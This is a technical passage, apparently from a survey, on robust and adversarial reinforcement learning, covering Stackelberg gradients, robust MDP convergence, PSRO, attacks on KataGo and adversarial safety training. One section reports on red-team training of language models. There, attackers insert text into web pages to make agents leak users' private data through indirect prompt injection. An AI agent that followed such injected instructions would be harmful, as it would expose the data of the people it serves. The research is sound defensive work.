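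$$\frac{dV}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta V-\nabla^2_{\theta\psi}U\left(\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}U\right)^{-1}\nabla_\psi V .$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient, and the second is the effect of the adversary's reaction.

When the policy and the adversary are exact opponents, $U=-V$, so $\nabla_\psi V$ is also zero at the best response and the extra term vanishes. A double loop that solves a minimax problem well therefore needs only the ordinary gradient. The ordinary gradient is also enough when the best response stays at the edge of the budget, as $y=-1/2$ did above, although the formula doesn't apply there because the adversary's gradient isn't zero.

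The extra term matters most when the adversary has its own goal. Suppose the defender puts effort $x$ into tracing attackers, at a cost of $\tfrac12x^2$, and the adversary puts effort $y$ into an attack that does damage $y$. Tracing doesn't reduce the damage, but it makes attacks less rewarding:

$$V=-y-\tfrac12x^2,\qquad U=(1-x)\,y-\tfrac12y^2 .$$

The defender's ordinary gradient is $-x$, so a defender that follows it stops tracing ($x=0$). The adversary then plays $y=1$, and the defender gets −1. The adversary's best response is $y=1-x$, so accounting for that response adds $+1$ to the gradient. The defender then raises $x$ to 1, where the adversary's best response is not to attack, and gets −0.5.

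A penalty has a milder effect. Suppose the adversary incurs a penalty of $\tfrac12y^2$ in the game $xy$, but the defender's objective is only $xy$. The adversary's best response is $y=-x$, so the defender's return is $-x^2$. The full derivative of this return is $-2x$, while the ordinary gradient, which holds $y$ fixed, is only $-x$. If the defender's objective also includes the penalty, the game is zero-sum again and the extra term in the full derivative disappears.

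The term also corrects for an adversary that has not finished learning. With the penalty in both objectives, suppose $x=0.2$ and $y=0.3$. The ordinary gradient is $+0.3$, which moves the defender away from the saddle point. The extra term is $-(x+y)=-0.5$, so the Stackelberg gradient is $-0.2$, which is what the ordinary gradient would be if the adversary were at its best response. The correction is exact only because this function is quadratic. For a neural network it is approximate, and the approximation may be poor if the adversary is far from its best response.

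### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The matrix $\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}U$, called the Hessian, has one row and one column per adversary weight. RARL's adversary for HalfCheetah had about 5,700 weights, so its Hessian would have more than 32 million entries. The Hessian for a network with a million weights would have a trillion. Huang and colleagues estimate the Hessian from sampled runs and note that this can become prohibitively slow.

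The usual solution is to avoid building the matrix, since the gradient requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector. The conjugate gradient method finds this product by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by trial vectors. In *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) estimated that each multiplication takes about 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary gradient, and found that five were enough. The leader's update therefore takes about as much computation as 7.5 ordinary gradients. Total training time only about doubled, because simulation takes up most of it.

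The Hessian may also have no inverse, as in the game $xy$, where it is zero. Adding a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix fixes this. The defender's gradient in that game then becomes $y-x/\lambda$, and for small steps the spiral turns inwards. A large $\lambda$ keeps the updates stable but shrinks the extra term, so the gradient approaches the ordinary one as $\lambda$ grows.

### Experiments with the Stackelberg gradient

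Huang and colleagues changed the adversary's goal as well as the defender's gradient. The adversary's reward is $\alpha$ times the defender's loss plus $1-\alpha$ times the return of a third policy, which trains in the environment the adversary creates. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the adversary is rewarded for creating situations that defeat the defender but another policy could handle.

On the highway with $\alpha=0.5$, the defender learned to merge and then move straight on to the far lane, out of the other car's way. Five policies per method were tested for 48 episodes each, with the other car's aggressiveness varied from 0 to 10. The new method had a much higher average reward and a lower variance than minimax training or training without an adversary. In a second task, the adversary delayed a lunar lander's controls by up to ten steps. The method's advantage was clearest at fixed delays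 of zero to three steps. At delays longer than four steps, every method did badly. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 or 0.5 worked well, while 0 gave fragile policies and 0.6 and 1 gave overly cautious ones.

These comparisons mix the effects of the new goal and the new gradient. To separate them, Huang and colleagues kept the goal fixed with $\alpha=0.5$ and changed only the learning rule. The Stackelberg gradient trained more steadily and gave less variable results than either one-to-one alternation or three adversary updates per defender update, although they used five random seeds, which is few for a claim about variance.

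Yang and colleagues used 20 seeds on Hopper, with an adversary pushing on the foot. Adding the Stackelberg gradient to MADDPG, which trains both parties with a shared value network, raised the hopper's average score under attack from 1,602 to 5,114. Each hopper faced the adversary it had trained with, so a weaker adversary could explain part of the increase. Under random forces, a fairer test, the Stackelberg policies scored at least 2.2 times as high.

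They also tried an approximation that takes less compute, giving the adversary ten times as many updates as the defender. With PPO, this raised the score under attack only from 474 to 522, which was not statistically significant. The two comparisons use different base algorithms, so they don't show that the exact derivative is responsible for the difference. The Hopper runs also used $\lambda=5{,}000$, and how much of the extra term remains under such heavy damping depends on the size of the Hessian.

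Even in theory, the Stackelberg gradient is guaranteed to converge only under regularity conditions and when it starts near a local solution. At such a solution, neither party can gain by a small change, given that the adversary reacts, but a much better policy may exist elsewhere.

### When robust policy gradients reach the global optimum

A stationary point is a policy that no small change can improve to first order. In an ordinary MDP, every stationary point is globally optimal if the process can start in any state, even though the return isn't concave in the action probabilities. This property, called gradient dominance, holds because a suboptimal policy always has a better action in some state, and shifting a little probability to that action raises the return.

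*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the property does not carry over to robust MDPs in general, contrary to claims in the 2022 double-loop paper and several others. The proof uses an example with three states and two possible models. The version of the example below gives the same numbers.

The process has two ordinary states and one costly state, and leaving the costly state incurs a cost of 1. In each model, one ordinary state is exposed and the other is safe, and the two models reverse these roles. From either ordinary state, action $a_1$ leads to the exposed state. Action $a_2$ leads from the exposed state to the costly state, but stays put in the safe state. From the costly state, the process moves to the safe state. The process starts in each ordinary state with probability 0.45 and in the costly state with probability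 0.1, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$.

Always playing $a_1$ never leads to the costly state, so the expected cost is the unavoidable 0.1. Always playing $a_2$ leads there once if the process starts in the exposed state, which adds $0.45\times0.9$ for a total of 0.505. If a policy that plays $a_2$ switches to $a_1$ one time in a hundred, it occasionally leaves the safe state for the exposed one, and $a_2$ then takes it to the costly state. This raises the expected cost to 0.58, and choosing each action with equal probability raises it to 1.94. Changing the policy in only one of the ordinary states doesn't help either, because the adversary picks the model in which that state is safe.

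Always playing $a_2$ is thus a local optimum whose cost is five times the lowest possible. Kitamura and colleagues prove that if gradient steps start there and their size $\eta$ is small enough, no action probability ever changes by more than $3\eta$.

A better algorithm can't fully solve this problem. With a finite list of models, trying them all is a quick way to find the worst one for a given memoryless policy, but finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy is still NP-hard. At $\gamma=0.9$, where a policy's cost is at most 10, even finding one within 3.6 of the optimum is NP-hard.

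Kitamura and colleagues also give two conditions, either of which restores the guarantee. The first is that each policy has only one set of worst-case transition probabilities, which covers adversaries that change only rewards and adversaries with a strong enough penalty. The second is that one of the worst-case models is at least as bad as the others for every action in every state, which rules out conflicting directions of improvement. This covers (s,a)-rectangular sets and factor models. Under either condition, the number of updates needed for an error of $\epsilon$ is at most proportional to $\epsilon^{-4}(1-\gamma)^{-18}$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the second factor alone is $10^{18}$, so the bound proves convergence but is little help in estimating running time.

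It is not known whether the guarantee holds for s-rectangular sets, although dynamic programming solves those problems efficiently. When these sets are closed, bounded and convex, *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) suggests trying to prove it by shrinking each set slightly so that its boundary has no flat parts, which makes the worst case unique, and then letting the shrinkage go to zero. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that the guarantee holds but list it as unproved.

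*Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also states global convergence, for a double loop with softmax policies, which turn a table of scores into probabilities. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states it for a method that updates the policy and the adversary together and needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ steps. In the paper's own tests, this method was faster and more stable than a double loop. Given the hardness result, neither guarantee can extend to arbitrary uncertainty sets unless P = NP.

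### The continuous-time result

Robots and chemical processes change continuously, so a differential equation often describes them better than a sequence of discrete steps. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, June 2026) gives convergence results for this setting. The adversary chooses parameters of the differential equation. Each pass of the outer loop takes one policy step, and an inner loop then improves the adversary until it is within a shrinking tolerance of its best response.

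With exact gradients, the policy's error falls geometrically. Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ policy steps and $\log^2(1/\epsilon)$ gradient evaluations. When gradients are estimated from runs, it takes about $1/\epsilon^2$ samples according to the theorem, ignoring logarithms, although the paper gives $1/\epsilon^3$ in some passages.

These global guarantees rest on strong assumptions. The main one is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a constant multiple of the gap to the optimal value, and so assumes that there are no suboptimal stationary points. For general policies, the supporting proof requires the gradient signal in each state to be at least as large as the expected remaining cost. A tabular softmax policy violates this near a deterministic optimum, where its gradient shrinks to zero while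 the remaining cost stays positive.

The proof requires that keeping the adversary's parameters inside the uncertainty set never removes more than a fixed share of the gradient. This fails if the worst case is on the set's boundary, as it often is, so Veeravalli and colleagues suggest stopping slightly inside the boundary. The proof also requires that how often the policy visits each state not change too much from one adversary to the next. They say that rectangularity may be necessary for the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, and that non-rectangular sets may need a correction that worsens the bound.

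| Method | Inner problem | Uncertainty set and other conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgradient steps on a policy table | Exact worst-case model at every step | (s,a)-rectangular, factor model, or unique worst-case transitions; every state a possible start | Global optimum |
| The same | The same | Any closed, bounded set, including s-rectangular ones | Close to a nearly stationary point |
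| Continuous-time double loop | Solved to a shrinking tolerance | Polyak-Łojasiewicz conditions, which may require rectangularity; limited change between adversaries | Global optimum |
| Stackelberg gradient | Interior best response, invertible Hessian | No rectangularity; start near the solution | Local equilibrium |

The second row's error shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ updates, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. For general sets of models, even finding the exact worst-case model is NP-hard, as the Hamiltonian cycle proof showed. RARL meets none of these conditions, because its adversary is a partly trained network and its return need not satisfy any form of gradient dominance in the weights.

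## Training against a growing set of adversaries

RARL and ATLA train the defender against the newest version of a single adversary. Once the defender resists an attack, the adversary moves on to another, and the old attack disappears from the training data. Later updates can then undo the defence, because the defender loses no reward by forgetting it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary that alternates between two patterns of attack, A and B. While the defender learns to resist A, it forgets how to resist B, so the adversary returns to B and the defender must relearn that defence.

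A network can forget like this even if a single policy could resist both attacks. In rock-paper-scissors the problem is more basic, because every fixed move loses to some other move and only a random mixture is safe. Continuing to train against earlier adversaries helps in both cases. The designer must then decide how often to use each adversary and when to stop. An exact method exists for finite games.

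### The double oracle algorithm

Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published the double oracle algorithm in 2003, for planning in MDPs whose costs an adversary controls. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey, trace later methods back to it. An oracle here is a routine that returns a best response. The algorithm keeps a list of strategies for each party and repeats three steps:

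1. Solve the restricted game, in which each party may use only the strategies on its list. A linear program gives the probabilities.
2. Find each party's best response to the other's probabilities, searching all strategies and not only those on the list.
3. Add the best responses to the lists. If neither earns more than the restricted solution already did, stop.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win earn 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and let both parties start with rock.

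| Round | Strategies on each list | Restricted solution | Best response | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each with probability 1/3 | Any move | 0 |

In the second round both parties always play paper, because it beats rock and draws with itself. In the third, no move earns more than zero on average against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, so the algorithm stops. If each party had responded only to the other's latest move, they would have gone from scissors back to rock and cycled forever.

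In a finite game the algorithm must stop, because every round before the last adds a new strategy to at least one party's list. When it stops, neither party can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, so the restricted solution is a saddle point of the full game.

In the worst case the lists grow to include every strategy, as they did here. This is impractical for most MDPs, because even one with two actions in each of 100 states has about $10^{30}$ deterministic policies. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and Sandholm that, under certain assumptions about ties, the algorithm can take exponentially many rounds in games with many steps and hidden information. The algorithm is fast when good play requires only a few strategies. If rock-paper-scissors had a thousand extra moves that lost to the usual three, the algorithm would never add any of them.

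### Measuring the remaining weakness

The best responses also measure how far the current solution is from a saddle point. Let $\sigma$ be the defender's mixture in the restricted solution and $\tau$ the adversary's. The value $v^*$ of the full game then satisfies

$$\min_\nu V(\sigma,\nu)\ \le\ v^*\ \le\ \max_\pi V(\pi,\tau).$$

The left side is the defender's return against the adversary's best response, so $\sigma$ guarantees at least that much. The right side is the most that any policy earns against $\tau$, so no policy can guarantee more. The gap between the two sides is the exploitability of the pair, though some papers use the word for one party's share of the gap. In rock-paper-scissors, the gap is 2 in the first two rounds and 0 in the third.

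The defender's guarantee can get worse from one round to the next. Suppose the defender in rock-paper-scissors may also pass, which guarantees it a payoff of −0.1. The defender starts with only passing, and the adversary with only rock. The adversary gains nothing by changing its move, but the defender's best response to rock is paper. The next restricted solution is therefore always paper, which guarantees only −1 because the adversary could play scissors. A designer who may have to stop early should keep the mixture with the best guarantee so far.

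### Policy-space response oracles

Nobody can compute an exact best response for neural networks. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead use a policy trained by reinforcement learning. At the start of each training episode, the program draws one opponent from the solution of the restricted game. The opponents are frozen, so the learner's environment stays fixed, whereas simultaneous gradient steps spiral because each player's opponent keeps changing. The program then simulates episodes to estimate the new policy's return against each stored opponent. When each side has $k$ policies, adding one to each requires $2k+1$ estimates, and the linear program stays small. Most of the computation goes into training the policies.

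PSRO produces a mixture of networks, and the defender draws one at the start of each episode. An attacker that finds out which network the defender drew has the same advantage as a rock-paper-scissors player who knows the opponent will play rock. PSRO fixes the probabilities in advance, though a defender could also use its stored policies to adapt at deployment.

Solving the restricted game exactly can slow the search. In the second round of rock-paper-scissors, the solution gives rock zero probability, so the next policy trains only against paper. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every stored strategy a minimum probability. Another option is to train against all earlier opponents equally often, which resembles fictitious play, a method from 1951.

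PSRO keeps the double oracle guarantee only in a weaker form. If each trained policy earns within $\delta$ of a true best response, then

$$\text{true gap}\ \le\ \text{measured gap}+2\delta .$$

Without a known $\delta$, the measured gap is only a lower bound on the true one, because training may miss a weakness, as it did in the tests on the two-legged walker. Frans Oliehoek and colleagues therefore use the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a solution with a measured gap of zero, meaning that training found no improvement with the available computing power.

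In a finite game, PSRO still converges eventually if training always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. This condition gives no useful bound on the number of rounds, and noise in the estimated returns adds further error.

### GRAD and perturbations that change slowly

An ordinary perturbation budget lets an attack reverse completely between one step and the next, like a wind that blows hard from the east and then at once from the west. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a limit on how fast the perturbation $p_t$ may change:

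$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon .$$

The experiments kept the usual budgets for $\epsilon$ and generally set $\bar\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/5$, so a full reversal of the perturbation takes ten steps. The $\bar\epsilon$ limit has no effect if it is $2\epsilon$ or more. The adversary's state must include its last perturbation, because that determines which perturbations it can choose next.

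Liang and colleagues' method, GRAD, is PSRO with this adversary. PPO trains both the policy and the adversary, each of which is a small network with memory. The budgets rise from zero to full size over the first half of training. Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on the robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. For each attack, they trained new adversaries against the finished policies and reported the median of ten training runs.

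The baselines for attacks on observations were WocaR-RL and two versions of PA-ATLA, one of which had also been trained against slowly changing attacks. For attacks on actions, they were WocaR-RL and two methods from 2019 designed for action noise. For attacks on both at once, Liang and colleagues also trained a version of ATLA against a combined adversary.

| What the adversary perturbs | How fast the perturbation may change | GRAD's lead over the baselines |
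|---|---|---|
| Observations | Slowly | 45% on average |
| Actions | No limit | 17% on Humanoid |
| Actions | Slowly | 40% on Humanoid |
| Both | No limit | Over 20% on Humanoid |
| Both | Slowly | At least 10%, and 30% on several robots |

In a further test, the attack on observations had to stay close to the average of its last ten perturbations. These are the mean returns:

| Robot | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL | GRAD |
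|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better baseline ranges from 5% on HalfCheetah, which is less than one standard deviation, to 36% on Humanoid. When Liang and colleagues changed the robots' physics, GRAD also did better than a method designed to handle simulator errors, but its return could still fall sharply. Limiting the range of HalfCheetah's back joint reduced GRAD's return from 6,047 to 1,369, compared with 1,143 for the best alternative.

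These results don't show how much the growing set of adversaries contributed. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA baselines trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the task. Training GRAD took about 20 hours on one V100 GPU for each of the smaller robots and 40 hours for each of the others. The convergence proof assumes a finite number of actions, so it doesn't apply to these robots, whose actions vary continuously.

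The attack is also useful for testing other methods. Against a WocaR-RL policy, it did the most damage at a limit of $\bar\epsilon=0.02$ and less as the limit was relaxed. The ordinary budget also allows every slowly changing attack, so the less restricted adversaries must have missed stronger attacks. Liang and colleagues suggest that the narrower search makes good attacks easier to find, and that a steady push in one direction is harder to balance against than alternating pushes.

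### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The experiments on KataGo by Tseng and colleagues show that a defender can keep beating earlier adversaries and still lose to the next one. In each of the nine rounds, the program played 18% of its training games against the newest adversary and the rest against itself, and its training data still contained games from all the earlier rounds. When it searched at least 16 positions per move, each new version usually beat every adversary it had trained against.

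The freshly trained adversary won 81% of games against the final version when the program searched 512 positions per move. If the players draw lots for colours, perfect play wins at least half the games, so the program's worst-case win rate was at least 31 percentage points below that of perfect play. When the program searched 4,096 positions per move, this adversary won only 4%. But the adversary from the ninth round, which had been trained alongside the program, still won 42% when the program searched 65,536 positions. Its training used 26% as much compute as the program's.

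All the adversaries in the nine rounds used ring-shaped groups, with differences in size and position that matter little to a human player. The program apparently learned a defence against each variant without learning how to judge rings in general. A growing set of adversaries prevents forgetting, but the defender still has to generalise to attacks outside the set.

KataGo's developers had a similar experience with training from hand-picked positions. Tseng and colleagues found a different kind of attack on the December 2023 network. It gets KataGo to give up two stones, then uses the rule against repeating positions to prevent recapture. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from this attack and from a new ring attack to the training data. Another ring attack then beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games,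 even when the network searched 65,536 positions per move.

Changing the network's design didn't help. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, but it still lost 78% of games to a ring attack adapted to it.

None of this tests PSRO, because each adversary trained only against the latest program and nobody solved a restricted game between the stored versions. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO as one possible remedy. A major obstacle is that finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defences, and PSRO might need many more than nine attacks.

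### Attacking and defending language models

A chatbot sees the prompt before it answers, so in principle one policy that answers every prompt well is best against every adversary, and the defender doesn't need to mix strategies the way a rock-paper-scissors player does. But a network trained only on recent attacks may forget how to answer older ones.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one model in both roles. As adversary $\pi_A$ it rewrites a request into a prompt $y_A$, and as defender $\pi_D$ it gives the answer $y_D$. A reward $r$ between −1 and 1 rates the answer, and the basic objective is

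$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb E\,[\,r(y_A,y_D)\,].$$

A defender at a Nash equilibrium provably gives safe answers to every prompt, provided that a plain refusal earns zero reward. The defender could refuse everything, so its average reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt gave it a negative average reward, the adversary would do better by always sending that prompt, which contradicts the equilibrium.

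*MAGIC* (2026) points out that this guarantee is about averages. A defender could meet it and still give a harmful answer worth −1 one time in ten, if its other answers averaged at least 1/9. Training also never reaches an exact equilibrium over all possible prompts.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against making the two models exact opponents, because an adversary could then win by getting the defender to write gibberish. Their adversary $\rho$ instead earns reward when the defender $\pi$ complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Each model solves its own problem:

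$$\max_\rho\ \mathbb E[R_{\text{att}}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \max_\pi\ \mathbb E[R_{\text{def}}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL terms keep both models close to their original versions, so they keep writing readable text. In each update, the adversary writes two versions of a request and the defender answers each one twice. A third model judges which answers and which attack were better, and the update makes the preferred ones more likely. Neither model is trained to a best response before the other changes.

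For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 31.6% to 4.7%, compared with 16.8% for the method of Liu and colleagues. Attacks that adapt to the defender succeeded more often. The success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% for an attack that writes readable prompts, and from 61.6% to 25.3% for one that searches for unreadable strings.

Paulus and colleagues store no earlier adversaries, but they generate the training examples with a running average of each model's recent weights. One set of attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against a model trained with the full method. This rose to 16.6% when the adversary stopped learning to attack, and to 49.5% without the running average.

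### Keeping earlier versions of the language models

Wang and colleagues store every earlier adversary. Their defender is an agent that carries out tasks on web pages. The adversary inserts text into those pages to try to make the agent leak the user's private data, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A leak gives the adversary a reward of 1 and the defender −1, and a completed task reverses these rewards. If the task fails without a leak, both get −1, so the game isn't quite zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues call it that.

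In each round, the defender trains against adversaries drawn evenly from all stored versions, while the adversary trains only against the latest defender. Both make 16 attempts at each task and learn by making the actions from better-than-average attempts more likely. The double oracle guarantee doesn't apply because the method doesn't solve a restricted game and the final defender is a single network.

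Against the strongest adversary, Gemma 3 12B leaked data in 55% of episodes before adversarial training, 41% after training against only the latest adversary, and 34% after training against all the adversaries. The differences were much smaller on a separate benchmark, where attack success rates were 6.3%, 6.6% and 5.4% respectively.

The success rate of each new adversary against the newest defender roughly measures the defender's remaining weakness. This rate rose from 24% after five rounds to 37% after fifteen, so the adversaries were improving faster than the defender. With a second model, Qwen3 14B, the final adversary succeeded more often against the final defender (17%) than against the untrained one (12%).

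OpenAI varied the defenders instead. According to its description, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), it trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, and a set of different defending models at the same time. It then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that this model failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. *GPT-Red* (2026) attributes such gains to jointly increasing the adversary's search for each attack, the compute for training the models against each other, and the number of training environments.

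Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, store earlier versions of both parties. The defender earns 1 for completing a task safely, −0.2 for failing it safely and −1 if the attack succeeds. The adversary earns 1 for a successful attack and at most 0.05 otherwise. PPO trains each party against a mixture of current and earlier opponents. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on 1,187 test cases, where the adversary could revise its attack during a task:

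| Training | Attack success | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Against the current adversary | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Against current and earlier adversaries | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Adding earlier opponents reduced attack success by only 2.3 percentage points, and chance could account for some of that because each method was trained only once. The stored adversaries were more useful in the imitation stage. Zhang and colleagues used these adversaries to attack two other language models, kept the runs in which those models finished the task safely, and trained the defender to copy those runs. When they applied this stage to the untrained model, attack success was 15.0% with demonstrations collected under fixed attacks and 6.0% with those collected under the stored adversaries.

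They then froze the final defender and trained the adversary further against it. The new attacks succeeded at most 0.59% of the time, which suggests that the defender has very low exploitability. But that adversary was built on the same base model as the defender. On another benchmark, where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, 14.1% succeeded, down only slightly from 15.8% before the imitation stage.

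## Choosing how strong an adversary to defend against

The designer has to decide what each adversary may do. In the example of the machine that can run fast or slowly, the adversary could raise the breakdown probability from 0.1 to 0.3, and the robust policy ran the machine slowly for a return of 15. If the limit had been 0.2, running fast would have guaranteed a return of at least 15.07, so the robust policy would have run the machine fast. Defending against the stronger adversary also lowers the return by 2.19, from 17.19 to 15, if the true probability is 0.1.

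Neural policies can lose much more performance when they are trained to be robust. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* compares three ways of training the same robots. Each cell gives the average return without an attack, then the lowest average return under six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Strongest adversary | Milder adversary plus ordinary training |
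|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduced the ordinary return by 32% to 72%. The paper attributes most of this loss to the search for a policy. A strong adversary sharply lowers the objective wherever a policy is fragile, which leaves deep valleys in the objective between good policies, and gradient steps often stop at a policy that is robust but poor. In a toy problem with two states, about a third of the starting policies ended at such a policy.

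The milder adversary changes the policy's action probabilities as much as it can, whether or not that lowers the return. Even without the ordinary training, policies trained against it earned returns 75% to 156% higher when not attacked than policies trained against the strongest adversary, and their worst-case returns were 4% to 209% higher. So training against a harsher adversary doesn't necessarily produce a more robust policy.

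In theory, the trade-off disappears if no permitted false observation changes which action is best, because the optimal policy for the ordinary MDP then loses nothing under attack. A robot's best torque varies with its joint angles, so real robots probably meet this condition only approximately. The result also doesn't cover changes to transition probabilities, which do create a trade-off for the machine.

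### Setting the radius from data

When the uncertainty comes from a limited sample, statistics can set the radius. Grand-Clément suggests an interval around each observed frequency, with a width that depends on the number of observations. Suppose the machine broke down in 10% of $N$ steps of fast running. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability exceeds the observed frequency by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

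$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}} .$$

After 100 steps, $\epsilon$ is 0.12 and fast running guarantees only 14.66, so the defender should run the machine slowly. After 1,000 steps, $\epsilon$ is 0.039 and fast running guarantees 16.30. Fast running becomes the better choice at about 140 steps.

The coverage guarantee follows almost immediately. Let $P^0$ be the true model and $c$ the worst-case return of the chosen policy $\pi^*$ over the set $\mathcal P$. Whenever $P^0$ is in $\mathcal P$, the true return is at least $c$, so

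$$\Pr\big(V(\pi^*,P^0)\ge c\big)\ \ge\ \Pr(P^0\in\mathcal P).$$

This holds even though $\pi^*$, $c$ and $\mathcal P$ all depend on the same sample. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) extends guarantees of this kind from finite problems to much more general state and action spaces. The extension works with any distance for which the designer can find a radius that gives the required coverage.

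The guaranteed return may hold even when the true model is outside the set, for instance because the machine is more reliable than the data suggested. A 95% set can therefore be larger than a 95% guarantee requires. With 10,000 unknown probabilities, all the intervals must hold at once, so the 5% chance of error is divided among them, which makes each interval about twice as wide as a 95% interval for a single probability. A rectangular adversary then sets every probability to the worst end of its interval, although a sample is extremely unlikely to be that misleading about all 10,000 at once.

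### Setting limits from what can change

More data doesn't help if the environment changes after the data are collected. A million steps on a test bench give a very narrow interval, but the machine may break down more often in a damp factory. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) notes that the usual radius depends on whether the designer is concerned about limited data or a changed environment. It proposes a set of mixtures of several plausible models, such as different patterns of customer demand. This set is small when the models agree and grows as they diverge, but the designer still has to think of the right models.

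For a deliberate attack, the limits on the adversary should come from the attacker's access. Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, point out that an attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, which restricts how often and how strongly it can interfere. However, they chose their budgets for the simulated robots to match earlier papers, so that results are comparable, rather than deriving them from a particular attacker's equipment.

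A robot's mass may differ from the simulator's, but it doesn't change from step to step, so the adversary can reasonably choose such physical unknowns once per episode. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, these episode-long changes often leave the task solvable, but some weaknesses appear only under a well-timed attack.

### When the adversary can always win

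An oversized adversary set makes the defender cautious and can also stop it from learning. If every policy has a worst-case return of zero, as with an unlimited adversary in the three-state example, the objective is flat and provides no basis for choosing between policies.

A small penalty for trying makes things worse because the defender learns to give up. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a game called Lava World. The agent stands on a small platform surrounded by lava and looks for a goal it can't see. It loses 1 per step for up to 20 steps until it finds the goal. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a penalty of 15, which is less than the 20 it loses by searching to the end without finding the goal.

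The adversary places the goal and may put it in the lava. A minimax adversary always puts it there, so the penalty is 20 for searching the platform and 15 for jumping into the lava. The agent learns to jump immediately, and still does so when the goal is on the platform. Training on random goal positions led to the same behaviour because most positions were in the lava.

### Feasible adversarial training

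Lanier and colleagues' remedy, FARR, penalises the adversary for creating an environment in which nobody could succeed. The designer picks a threshold $\lambda$. An environment $e$ is feasible if some policy trained for it can earn at least $\lambda$, and the defender's return in the game becomes

$$V_\lambda(\pi,e)=\begin{cases}C & \text{if } \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',e)<\lambda,\\ V(\pi,e) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

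where $C$ is a large positive number. An adversary that wants to lower the defender's return therefore avoids infeasible environments.

In one of their examples, a robot decides whether to reach for a bowl that the adversary has hidden in an easy cabinet, an awkward one or a locked one. If reaching earns 2, 1 and −1 respectively, and not trying earns 0, the minimax robot never tries, because the bowl might be in the locked cabinet. With $\lambda=1$ and $C=500$, hiding the bowl in the locked cabinet would give the robot 500. The adversary therefore uses the awkward cabinet, and the robot always reaches and earns 1.

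FARR doesn't require knowing in advance which environments are feasible. It trains a separate policy for each candidate environment to see how well a policy can do there, and solves the game with PSRO. Each round adds three randomly chosen environments, so the adversary searches without learning. Random search is adequate for a few parameters, but when there are many it is likely to miss rare dangerous combinations.

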